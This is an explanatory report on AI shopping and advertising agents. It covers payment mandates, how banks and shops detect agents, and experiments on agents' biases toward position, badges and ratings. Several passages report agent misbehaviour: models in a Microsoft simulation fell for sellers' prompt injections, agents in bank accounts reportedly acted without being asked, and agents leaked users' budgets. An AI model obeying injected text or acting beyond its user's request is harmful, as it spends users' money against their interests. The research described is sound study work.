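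If the user had added the size to the mandate, the shop's software could have rejected the order, provided that the basket listed the size in a form the software could compare. But some brands run small, and the user may also need a wide fit, dislike orange or want a shop that takes returns. The software can check only the conditions written in the mandate. A mandate that covered every condition would leave the agent with little to decide, and writing it could take longer than buying the shoes.

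An approval step would have given the user one more chance to catch the mistake. "Men's running shoe, size 10, $140" on a phone screen is easy to correct if the user reads it. A signed mandate lets the agent buy without this check, and afterwards it is evidence that the user authorised a pair of running shoes, which may help the shop more than the user if they disagree about who should pay for the return.

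### Why an agent looks like its user

An agent has to reach the checkout before any of these payment checks can happen. A website's operator can't see the visitor, so it has to work out who is there from the password, cookies, network address and how the visitor moves around the site. If an agent has the user's password, or works in a browser where the user is already logged in, the most important of these signs point to the user.

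The remaining clues are getting weaker. Traditional bots were often easy to spot because they loaded hundreds of pages a minute or filled in forms instantly. An agent that reads a page, pauses and clicks one button behaves much more like a customer. OpenClaw can run on the user's own computer, in which case it also has the user's network address. Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a commentary on bank fraud, argues that this is the biggest technical difficulty in spotting fraud by agents, because banks built their controls assuming a human is behind every session.

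A dot works from a computer in the cloud, and a purchase from a data centre may look like fraud even if the user has just approved it with a fingerprint. OpenAI warns that some shops' systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases for reasons like this, and that some websites may block agents by accident.

Signed identification would help with these mistakes. OpenAI asks websites to recognise Web Bot Auth, the method of signing requests that Visa's protocol also builds on. Older bots often identified themselves with a line of text, such as a search engine's name, which any impostor could copy. But an impostor can't produce the signature without the secret key.

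In its guide for businesses, OpenAI also asks shops to have their fraud systems read user information in a header called "Forwarded", as Park explains. Websites normally use this header to pass on a visitor's original network address. The shop could then judge a purchase by the person behind it as well as by the cloud computer that sent it.

The wallet's tokens work in an ordinary checkout, so businesses can take the payment with their existing systems, as OpenAI says. But Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, argued that merchants will have to do most of the adjusting. Retailers that have spent years tuning their defences against automated checkouts now have to make exceptions for the bots they want. OpenAI is working with payment providers and four fraud-prevention companies, Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd, so that some shops can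 get these changes from a supplier.

A signed request shows which company's agent is visiting, but not whether the user asked for the purchase. A criminal's agent can leave its requests unsigned, and the website still has to guess who sent them. Signing also makes an agent easier to turn away, so agents that identify themselves may get into fewer shops than agents that pass as people, at least while large retailers are blocking outside agents.

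### Which shops let agents in

Retailers differ in how much they let agents do. QVC lets agents complete purchases, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Tapestry, which owns Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. Walmart has tried to get sales through AI tools without losing contact with the shopper. When someone picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket.

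Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, has gone further in letting agents buy. Since September 2026, its tools have let browser agents update a shopper's checkout and place the order (Southern, 2026, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*). The buyer has to confirm the order first. The tools give the agent a defined set of commands on the page, so it doesn't have to work out which button does what. They also build the approval step into the shop's side of the purchase, so it doesn't depend on the agent's developer alone.

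Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own. Steele, citing GeekWire, noted that Amazon moved to block Muse almost immediately. Amazon has also sued Perplexity over its shopping agent. United Airlines announced on 11 November 2026, two days before OpenAI released its wallet, that it would stop agents from booking tickets. Its policy also covers agents that come through travel agencies and aggregators.

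These policies matter more to a user than the details of a token. An agent with a valid payment token still can't buy from Amazon if Amazon blocks it, and it may compare prices only at the shops that admit it. If a user asks for the cheapest printer cartridge, the result may only be the cheapest one the agent could order.

Blocking costs shops money too. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports that organisations lose an average of $3 million a year each by turning away legitimate bots, a figure that depends on their own estimates. The article also cites Darwinium, which found that 52% of banks couldn't distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40% in other industries. Darwinium sells fraud-prevention software, so it has an interest in the problem, but the banks' own accounts also suggest that they have trouble telling the two apart.

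### Agents in customers' bank accounts

In September 2026, six large banks jointly warned that shopping agents could create fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). They feared that agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, and that the technology was moving faster than consumer protections and industry standards (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

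Payment tokens protect card details reasonably well but do much less to prevent scams. If a fake shop's website fools an agent, the agent can send the shop a valid payment, and the bank will see a customer's card, a genuine token and perhaps even a genuine approval.

A month later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts. The banks hadn't vetted or approved these agents. Customers had generally let them in by sharing their usernames and passwords, which breaks most banks' rules. "Unauthorised" in these reports therefore usually means that the bank hadn't agreed to the access, not that someone had broken in.

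Mills' sources also said that some agents had contacted call centres or had appeared to take actions that the customer hadn't asked for. These claims are hard to assess because the sources were unnamed and Mills gave no count of the accounts or figure for any money lost. Mills also reported that many banks can't tell whether an agent's activity comes from the user's instructions, so an action that looked independent may have been something the customer had requested, perhaps vaguely and days earlier. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it hadn't seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

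The better-supported finding is that agents are getting into bank accounts and that banks struggle to identify them. One executive told Mills that it was hard to tell an agent with a customer's permission from one that had gained access without it. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* covered the same findings a day later, but it relied on Axios' reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation.

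A bank also cannot tell from a login how much the agent may do unattended. The login looks the same whether the customer has asked the agent to list last month's subscriptions or told it to move money whenever the current account runs low. Signed identification would show the bank whose agent it was dealing with, but the bank would still need something like a mandate to know what the customer had allowed.

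Morgan Stanley has begun blocking agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them, according to Mills. Constantin also names the brokerage Schwab. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said that customers shouldn't give their passwords to anyone. Banks can only block agents they recognise, so the agents that are easiest to recognise may be blocked first.

Banks don't expect to refuse agents permanently. Mills found that most have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, much as they already let budgeting software such as Quicken see a customer's transactions.

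## How an agent chooses what to buy

Dots and Muse ask before they pay for a product, but they do most of the comparing on their own. Researchers have mostly studied how agents choose by testing them in simulated shops, where nobody approves the purchases and no goods change hands. The better models follow explicit instructions, such as a budget or a brand, almost perfectly. When the request leaves room for judgement, their choices also depend on things that have little to do with the product, such as where it appears on the page. The most detailed measurements are of models from 2024 and 2025, and the effects may be larger or smaller in the agents people use now.

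### How a mock shop reveals preferences

In a real shop, it is hard to tell why an agent bought something. Popular products tend to be near the top of the page and to have good ratings and many reviews. If the agent buys the first product in the list, it may have responded to any of these.

In a mock shop, researchers can separate the influences on an agent's choice. They shuffle the products at random, change the prices and ratings, and attach labels such as "Sponsored" to randomly chosen products. Over thousands of trials, every product appears in every position. If the agent still picks the top-left product more often than the others, the position itself must be influencing its choice.

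To put numbers on these effects, researchers often use the logit model, a standard tool in economics. It gives each product a utility, u, which is a score for how attractive the agent finds it. The probability that the agent picks product i is

P(i) = exp(u_i) / sum of exp(u_j)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum covers every product on the page. The utility is itself a sum, with one part for the price, one for the rating, one for the position and so on. Researchers look for the values of these parts that best fit the choices they observed.

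Suppose a page shows two identical kettles, both with a utility of 0. The agent picks each half the time. If one kettle moves to a position that adds 0.5 to its utility, the agent picks it 1.65 / (1.65 + 1) = 62% of the time, since exp(0.5) is about 1.65 and exp(0) is 1, although nothing about the kettle has changed. On a page of eight identical kettles, the same move would raise its share from 12.5% to 19%.

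### Position, badges and ratings

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used this method in a mock shop named ACES to test agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent received a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, with listings taken from Amazon. Its instructions were to choose something that would suit a typical person, and it put one product in the cart without asking anybody.

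The researchers used eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each kind, they generated 500 versions of the page with random positions and labels, and with altered prices, ratings and review counts. The labels were "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) and a warning that only a few items remained.

The table shows how several changes would affect a product that the agent otherwise picks 10% of the time. The figures for labels and ratings are from the study, and those for position and price come from putting its estimates into the logit formula.

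| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Price lower by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

With all three models tested, an extra tenth of a star in a product's rating increased its sales more than a 10% discount did. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving the product up a row increased sales even more. With those two models, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales, compared with a price increase of only about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

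The best column also differed between models. An unbiased agent choosing among eight identical products would buy from each position 12.5% of the time. The study estimates that GPT-4.1 would buy from the top-left corner about 37% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 would do so 11% of the time because it favoured the two middle columns. A shop therefore can't offer sellers one position that is best for all agents.

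Advertising to agents may still help sellers despite the small penalty for the "Sponsored" label. The estimate compares products in the same position, so it excludes any gain from moving to a better position, which is usually why a seller buys an ad.

Which brands sold also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models. Some stapler brands made no sales. If millions of people delegated their shopping to the same few models, a brand could lose most of its customers because of a bias the shoppers didn't know about. This extrapolates from one prompt with no stated preferences, and real users' requests would vary more.

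Allouah and colleagues also tested the models on choices with a right answer. All three made almost no mistakes when told to stay within a budget or to buy a particular colour or brand. They did worse when they had to notice for themselves that one product was cheaper or better rated. When one of a set of otherwise identical products was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. GPT-4.1 also failed to choose the cheapest of several identical products in about 9% of trials when the discount was very small. These mistakes cost little, since missing a 1% discount on a $20 lamp loses 20 cents, and the models made fewer of them as the differences grew.

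Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when the researchers gave them a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot, so it doesn't come only from how a model reads images. An agent that uses a shop's API could have the same problem. Telling the agents to put price first had more effect, making them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label.

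An update to a model can also make what a seller or user has learned about it out of date. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

### Listings written for agents

If agents respond to the wording of a listing, sellers have a reason to write for them. To test this, Allouah and colleagues first recorded what each buying agent chose in 200 trials per product category. They then picked a product at random from those with some sales and gave a second AI model the product's features, the page and every competitor's share of sales. They told this model to rewrite the product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. Finally, they repeated the 200 trials with the new description and the same shuffled positions.

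On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but in a quarter of the combinations of model and product, the gain was large and statistically significant. One mousepad gained 22 points with GPT-4.1, and a phone cover gained 24 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This was one attempt by one seller. The shares on a page add up to 100%, so if every seller rewrote its descriptions, many of the gains would cancel out. Better descriptions could help users if they made relevant facts easier to find. However, a product that gains 20 points from a rewrite hasn't become any better, so some users must be getting a different product for reasons unrelated to its quality.

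### Nudges, and how people compare

Sellers can also add a line of praise to a product's page. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how such lines affect the choices of 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their software altered each page of an imitation shop before the agent saw it. The agent had two similar products open in separate browser tabs and had to put one in the cart.

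The study used 50 pairs of products and ten short lines of text, or "nudges", such as claims that the product was a best seller or was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. Each nudge appeared on the first product, on the second or on neither. The researchers ran further trials in which both products had the same rating, or the same rating and the same price. In total, they ran more than 80,000 trials.

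GPT-5 showed a pattern that held for many of the models. In the ordinary trials, a higher rating raised its chance of choosing a product by 62 percentage points, a lower price by 25 points and a nudge by 13 points. When the ratings were equal, the effect of a lower price rose to 76 points. When ratings and prices were both equal, the effect of a nudge rose to 53 points. Cherep and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which the agent decides by rating if it can, then by price, and then by the nudge.

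Some smaller models tended simply to choose the first product listed. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it came first, and ratings, prices and nudges barely affected its choice.

Of the ten nudges, the Wirecutter line had the largest effect. If the claim is true, the agent is right to consider it, but a dishonest seller could type the same words. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second, and a shopper who responds to that offer isn't biased. The averages for nudges therefore combine responses to manipulation with sensible responses to useful information.

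For comparison, 30 people each made 50 choices between the same products. A nudge shifted their choices by about 10 points, a lower price by 9, a higher rating by 5 and the order of the products by 4. Only the nudge's effect was statistically significant. The four effects averaged about 7 points for people, compared with 13 for the least sensitive model and 31 for the most sensitive.

Greater sensitivity isn't always worse, since a user who wants the cheaper of two equally rated cables would be happy with an agent that picks it every time. The small effects among people may also reflect differences in taste, or carelessness when making 50 choices for a study. The evidence that agents really differ from human shoppers is strongest for ratings. Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which an extra half star raised sales by about 5%, while in ACES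 an extra tenth of a star raised a product's share by at least half. The settings differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap is very large. In ACES, agents responded to price about as strongly as human shoppers do.

Customer ratings are a poor guide to objective quality, according to research that Cherep and colleagues cite, so an agent that relies heavily on them will sometimes pass over the better product. This reliance also gives dishonest sellers more reason to buy fake reviews.

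A user can override some of this. When the researchers told the agent that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of an expert nudge nearly disappeared. But the models tended to overreact to stated preferences. When told that the user valued experts highly, they followed the nudge almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. If a user mentions one preference in passing, the agent may choose on that basis alone.

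### What a sales line is worth in money

The share of trials in which a nudge works may not show how much strong nudges differ. Two sales lines might each work in 98% of trials, but one might stop working after a price rise of $2 and the other only after a rise of $20.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how strongly a sales line affects an agent's choice. They added the line to one of two matched products and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials, mostly with headphones and coffee machines. With six of the sales lines or combinations they tested, the agent chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, yet the price increases needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For $100 headphones, that is an increase of $1.60 to $21.40, depending on the sales line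 or combination used.

These experiments mainly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, along with others including Llama 3.3, so the amounts are a poor guide to what a sales line is worth to a seller today. The researchers also tested Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of text. Most of the sales lines had little effect on its choices, but the strongest claims about popularity did influence them.

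Some evidence suggests that the general pattern also holds for models newer than those in the first ACES experiments. A later poster on the project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro. It again reports that the effect of position varies by model, that "Sponsored" labels lower a product's chance of being chosen and that endorsements raise it. The poster doesn't give effect sizes for those models.

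*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more products than people did. Like people, they were less likely to open a listing further down the page, but the effect was smaller. They were least likely to open the listings in the middle, a pattern not seen in people. This suggests that agents could weaken the advantage of a high rank without removing it.

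### Markets with an agent on each side

In most of these experiments, the agent chooses from a fixed page. If the shop also has an agent, the two can discuss stock, special requests and prices. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to see how well this works.

In the larger version of the market, 100 customers' agents deal with the agents of 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a plate of flautas, outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, sends them messages, receives offers and pays for one. No person approves the payment, and no real money is involved.

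The researchers score each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set the value at twice the average price of the requested items. In an invented case, a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average, so its value is $40. Paying $18 at a restaurant that has everything gives a utility of $22. Paying $15 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating gives minus $15, because the value is lost and the money has gone. The scoring is harsh, since most people would get some enjoyment from tacos eaten indoors.

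When the market showed each agent the three best-matching businesses, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked about prices and amenities and came close to the best possible result. Results were worse with an ordinary keyword search, but agents using the leading models still did better than a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

More search results generally made the choices worse. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was on its lowest reasoning setting, so it might have done better at a higher one. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but this didn't lead to better purchases.

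One likely reason is that the agents tended to accept the first offer. Across models, they took the first of three offers between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. Taking the first offer does the user no harm when the offers are equally good, but if a better one would have arrived a few seconds later, the user loses out and businesses have more reason to reply quickly than to lower their prices.

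The order of search results made little difference to what GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose in this market. But GPT-4.1 had a strong position bias in ACES, so an agent that passes one test for bias may fail another with a different layout or task.

Some businesses in the simulation also tried to cheat, using fake awards, invented customer numbers, scare stories about rivals and prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and often sent all their payments to the cheating business when it used prompt injections. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics but sometimes fell for the strongest injection, which claimed that competing restaurants were under investigation or had been shut down over an E. coli outbreak.

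### What an agent gives away

An agent that talks to a seller may also reveal how much its user would pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested this with an agent buying wireless headphones from another agent. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a description of its user but was not told a budget. The six descriptions ranged from a graduate student on a tight budget to a serious audiophile, and the researchers assigned each one a maximum price between $50 and $500. In the other half, the agent was given a maximum price and strict orders to keep it secret.

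A third agent then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. It didn't see the description, the budget or the shop's catalogue, although the seller usually mentioned some prices.

Each extra $100 in the assigned maximum raised the estimate by about $100 on average with the descriptions, but by only $21 with the secret budgets. The estimates from descriptions were off by an average of $48, but they put the six types of buyer in the right order.

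The agent sometimes said that its user was a student, so the researchers removed jobs, hobbies, possessions and other personal details from the conversations and repeated the estimates. The estimates still rose by $93 for each extra $100. The agent for the student questioned whether a $40 upgrade was worth it, while the agent for the audiophile asked about technical details and didn't object to high prices. These questions are part of shopping well for each user, so telling the agent to be discreet probably wouldn't be enough.

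The experiment shows that the information leaks, but not that anybody pays more because of it. The selling agent was told to answer honestly and could offer a discount of up to 10%, but it didn't use the estimates to set prices. The researchers also made up the maximum prices, and a real graduate student might be willing to spend $300 on headphones. Every agent in the experiment ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. A model may be unusually good at reading conversations written by a copy of itself, so the result needs testing with a different company's model as the seller.

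A detailed description helps the agent find suitable headphones, but it also helps a seller guess how much it can charge the user. Alavi and Nozari suggest sending requests through an intermediary that anonymizes them, rotating the descriptions, or pooling the requests of many users. Each would make the shopping less personalized.

### Would a user notice a weaker agent?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real belongings. For a week in December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude buy and sell for them in an office marketplace on the messaging platform Slack. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend, and it posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking them. Anthropic says people shouldn't use agents this way in the real world.

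The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had, a mistake that an approval step would probably have caught. The participants were still broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a service that made deals for them. They were Anthropic employees who had volunteered, so other people might be less enthusiastic.

The company ran four versions of the market at the same time, and only one led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants didn't know about this difference.

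People represented by Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. These estimates could overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was also better at finding promising deals.

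Afterwards, participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Fairness ratings are a weak test, though, because someone whose item sold for $38 can't easily tell that another agent would have got $65.

The participants also ranked the four complete sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The split is consistent with that, but also with people noticing slightly, and 28 people are too few to distinguish the two. Someone might also sensibly prefer a set that cost a few dollars more but included something they really wanted.

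A user of a real shopping agent would have even less information, because the participants saw what both models had achieved for them, whereas a user normally sees one purchase by one agent. Telling the agent to bargain harder may not help either. In Project Deal, the choice of model mattered more than instructions to negotiate aggressively, which had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or, after accounting for the asking price, on the price paid.

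### Are agents better shoppers?

The best argument for letting agents shop is that they can compare more offers than a person has time for. Wadi and Ma found that agents search more widely than people. An agent can also read every return policy and apply a long list of requirements more thoroughly than most users would.

Whether an agent makes better purchases depends on the request. If a user wants a particular printer cartridge at the lowest price, there is a right answer, and the models tested in ACES followed explicit constraints almost perfectly. Comparing more shops should save money in this case, if the shops allow the agent access. If the user asks for "a good office lamp", the agent has to decide what counts as good, and the evidence suggests it will rely heavily on ratings, badges and position on the page.

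Looking at more offers can also make an agent's choice worse, as it did in the Microsoft simulation. The simulation had no human shoppers, so it didn't test whether people would have chosen better from 100 restaurants.

In late 2025, the best of ten models, GPT-5, scored 56% on *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a broader test that covers shopping, food, gaming and DIY. The test graded answers, not purchases, and today's models would probably do better.

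For open-ended purchases, the approval step could work better if the agent offered three options with reasons instead of a single basket. The user still wouldn't see what the agent left out, but could compare the three. Choosing takes time, so this makes more sense for a washing machine than for toothpaste.

### Who pays the agent's developer

So far, the agents' mistakes have come from weaknesses in their models, not from developers wanting to favour a seller. That could change if sellers pay the developers, as they did with OpenAI's Instant Checkout. Meta plans to fund Muse from transactions.

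How a commission affects the developer's incentives depends on how shops pay it. If every shop pays the same flat fee, the developer earns money when the user buys something but has no reason to prefer one shop over another. If the fee is a percentage, the developer also earns more when the user buys a more expensive product. At 3%, a $150 pair of running shoes brings in $4.50 and a $90 pair brings in $2.70. If only some shops pay, the developer has a reason to steer users towards those shops. None of this shows that Muse does any of these things, and a developer that steered users too obviously might lose them.

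MIT IDE's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* describes a related problem with agents that belong to a shop or marketplace. A retailer such as Walmart, which owns the agent Sparky, has an incentive to design its agent to favour its own sales. Economists compare these agents to rented bowling shoes, because they suit the place that provides them and the customer doesn't own them. A "bring-your-own" agent works for the user across many shops. Retailers don't control it, but any commissions its developer accepts can still influence what it buys.

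Experiments with human shoppers give some idea of what an assistant with a conflict of interest could do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people picked an eBook from a real catalogue using either an AI assistant or an ordinary search page. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,012 participants, and those whose assistant actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored books picked sponsored books substantially more often than people who saw them placed in search results. When participants could keep the book or take $1 instead, the promotion made no significant difference to their choice, so there was no clear sign that they had ended up with books they valued less.

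The participants made these purchases with an AI's help, so they could have resisted the sales talk. When an agent compares the products by itself, a developer that wanted to favour a sponsor could have the agent put the sponsored product in the basket and ask the user to approve the total, without needing to persuade anybody.

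## How agents buy advertising

The advertising platforms' own software does most of the automated buying of online ads. In October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta's automated ad products had annual revenue of over $60 billion, according to the trade publication Marketing Dive. Outside agents, which buy ads on an advertiser's behalf, handle far less money. Michael Barrett, chief executive of the ad technology company Magnite, expects spending through such agents to reach at most about $700 million in 2027, according to PPC Land (2026), another trade publication.

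Platforms' own systems also do more unattended than outside systems do. Once a campaign is running, a platform's system chooses who sees the ads, where and at what price, without human approval. According to *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026), nearly all the outside systems that companies had released by August 2026 only made recommendations or waited for approval.

### How an ad auction works

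When someone opens Instagram, many advertisers may want the same space on the screen, and Meta's software holds an auction to fill it. The highest bid doesn't always win, because a platform that charges by the click earns nothing from an ad nobody clicks. The platform therefore also estimates how likely the person is to click on each ad.

In a hypothetical auction, a bicycle shop bids $0.80 per click, and the platform expects a 3% chance of a click, so showing the shop's ad is worth 2.4 cents to the platform. A rival bids $1.20, but its ad has only a 1.5% chance of a click, so it is worth 1.8 cents and the bicycle shop wins. In one common type of auction, the shop pays just enough to beat the rival, which is $0.60 per click, because 3% of $0.60 is 1.8 cents. In another type, it pays its full bid. Platforms usually also adjust the ranking for ad quality.

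Auctions on ad exchanges have to finish within about a tenth of a second. This is too fast for a language model that reasons through each step, so an agent typically sets the goal, the budget and the ad, and leaves the bidding to ordinary software.

### What a click is worth

Automatic bidding software calculates how much to offer for each click. Suppose a sale is worth $40 to a shop before advertising costs, and 2% of clicks lead to a sale. Each click is then worth 2% of $40, or $0.80, and the shop loses money on average if it pays more.

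The software can also estimate the value of a click separately for each person. If someone who left a helmet in the basket yesterday has a 5% chance of buying after a click, that click is worth $2. A click from a stranger with a 0.5% chance is worth $0.20.

To make these estimates, the platform needs data on which clicks led to sales. Shops usually add code to their order confirmation page that reports each sale to the platform. If the code runs twice for every order, the platform will estimate that 4% of clicks lead to a sale and that a click is worth $1.60. The table shows what happens if the shop pays that much for each of 100 clicks.

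| | Platform's report | Shop's own records |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 4 | 2 |
| Advertising cost | $160 | $160 |
| Cost per sale | $40 | $80 |
| Profit after advertising | $0 | –$80 |

The platform reports that the campaign breaks even, while the shop loses $40 on every sale. The budget limits the total loss, and the actual price may be lower than $1.60 because it depends on what rivals bid.

Counting every sale twice causes a different problem if the shop hasn't set a target cost per sale. Meta recommends a bidding option that seeks the most results for the budget, with no cap on what each one costs. With this option, the error wouldn't necessarily change how much the campaign spends, but it would make the campaign appear to produce twice as many sales, which might persuade the owner to raise the budget.

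An owner who approves every ad won't catch this mistake, because the ads are fine. An agent that reads only the platform's report won't catch it either, and may well recommend spending more. Comparing the reported sales with the shop's own orders would reveal it, and an agent with access to both could do that every morning.

### Advantage+, Performance Max and AI Max

Advantage+ is Meta's suite of automated advertising tools. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), an advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country, and some images and text. Meta's system then decides who sees which version of the ad, where they see it and how much to bid. The system relies heavily on models that predict and rank, so it is closer to older automatic bidding than to an AI agent.

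A campaign has full Advantage+ status only if it uses three kinds of automation:

- **Budget:** the advertiser sets one budget for the whole campaign, and the system divides it between groups of ads.
- **Audience:** the advertiser can suggest who should see the ads, but the system can look beyond those suggestions. Location and minimum age remain firm limits in practice.
- **Placement:** the ads can appear anywhere in Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Threads and Meta's network of outside apps.

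If the advertiser excludes a single placement from the campaign, the campaign loses its Advantage+ status. Account-wide exclusions don't have this effect. The design gives advertisers a reason to accept all of the automation, even if they object to one part.

Meta has also removed some manual controls. In January 2025, it stopped letting advertisers use detailed targeting to exclude groups of people, and said that ads performed 22% better without these exclusions. Later that year, it introduced a feature that can spend up to 5% of a budget on placements the advertiser has excluded, if the system predicts better results there (Mobile Marketing Reads, *Meta tightens ad API rules, expands AI-driven targeting with new placement flexibility*). This may be a good use of money if the advertiser excluded a placement because of poor sales, but is less welcome if it didn't want its name to appear there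 at all.

Google has similar products. A Performance Max campaign can show ads in Google Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other places from one budget, and software chooses the mix. AI Max, which Google announced in May 2025, is a set of options for search campaigns. It can show an ad for searches that don't match the advertiser's keywords, rewrite the ad's text and send people to a different page of the advertiser's website.

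| System | What a person sets | What a person sees | What a person can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage+ | Goal, budget, location, minimum age, images and text | Spending and results, including by placement | Can pause the campaign or turn off automated features |
| Performance Max | Goal, budget, location, images, text and excluded search terms | Results, with a breakdown by channel since 2025 | Can pause the campaign or remove material |
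| AI Max | Budget, keywords and which options to use | Searches that triggered the ads, and their results | Can turn off the options or remove generated text |
| Outside agent | A brief, a budget and the agent's permissions | The platform's reports and the agent's summary | Can pause the campaign or withdraw the agent's access |

Pausing a campaign doesn't recover the money already spent or take back an ad that people have seen. Google may also exceed an advertiser's average daily budget, spending up to twice that amount on a busy day, although it limits the total over a month. On 23 April 2023, a fault at Meta used up some advertisers' daily budgets within hours, at prices well above normal.

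### How far Meta's full-automation plan has got

In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta wanted to let brands create and target ads entirely with AI by the end of 2026. A business would submit a budget and either a product image or a web address, and Meta's AI would generate the complete ad and choose its audience, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*. Verdict reported that Meta's tools at the time could produce variations of existing ads and make small adjustments to targeting.

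Ad targeting and buying were automated first. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta finished rolling out a setup process that automates sales, app and lead campaigns from the start, PPC Land reported. (A lead campaign collects potential customers' details.) Advertisers still supplied the images and text, but Meta's system could make nearly all the buying decisions.

In April 2026, Meta opened its AI business assistant to all advertisers. The assistant gave advice, fixed account problems and could update spending limits, and Meta promised that it would help plan and create campaigns later in the year, according to MediaPost's *Meta Rolls Out AI Business Assistant To All Advertisers, Agencies*. Meta said the assistant cut the cost of each result by 12% for small businesses, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers*. This number is hard to interpret because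 businesses that use the assistant may differ from those that don't.

In June, Meta announced what it called an "end-to-end" suite of AI advertising and marketing tools that would need only context and guidance from advertisers (Hale (2026), in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). The general Meta AI app had a smaller role. By August, it could read a business's campaign data and suggest budget changes, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Meta AI gets new tools to analyse and optimise ad campaigns*. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* quotes one of Meta's suggested prompts, which is for a report every Monday on what has worked.

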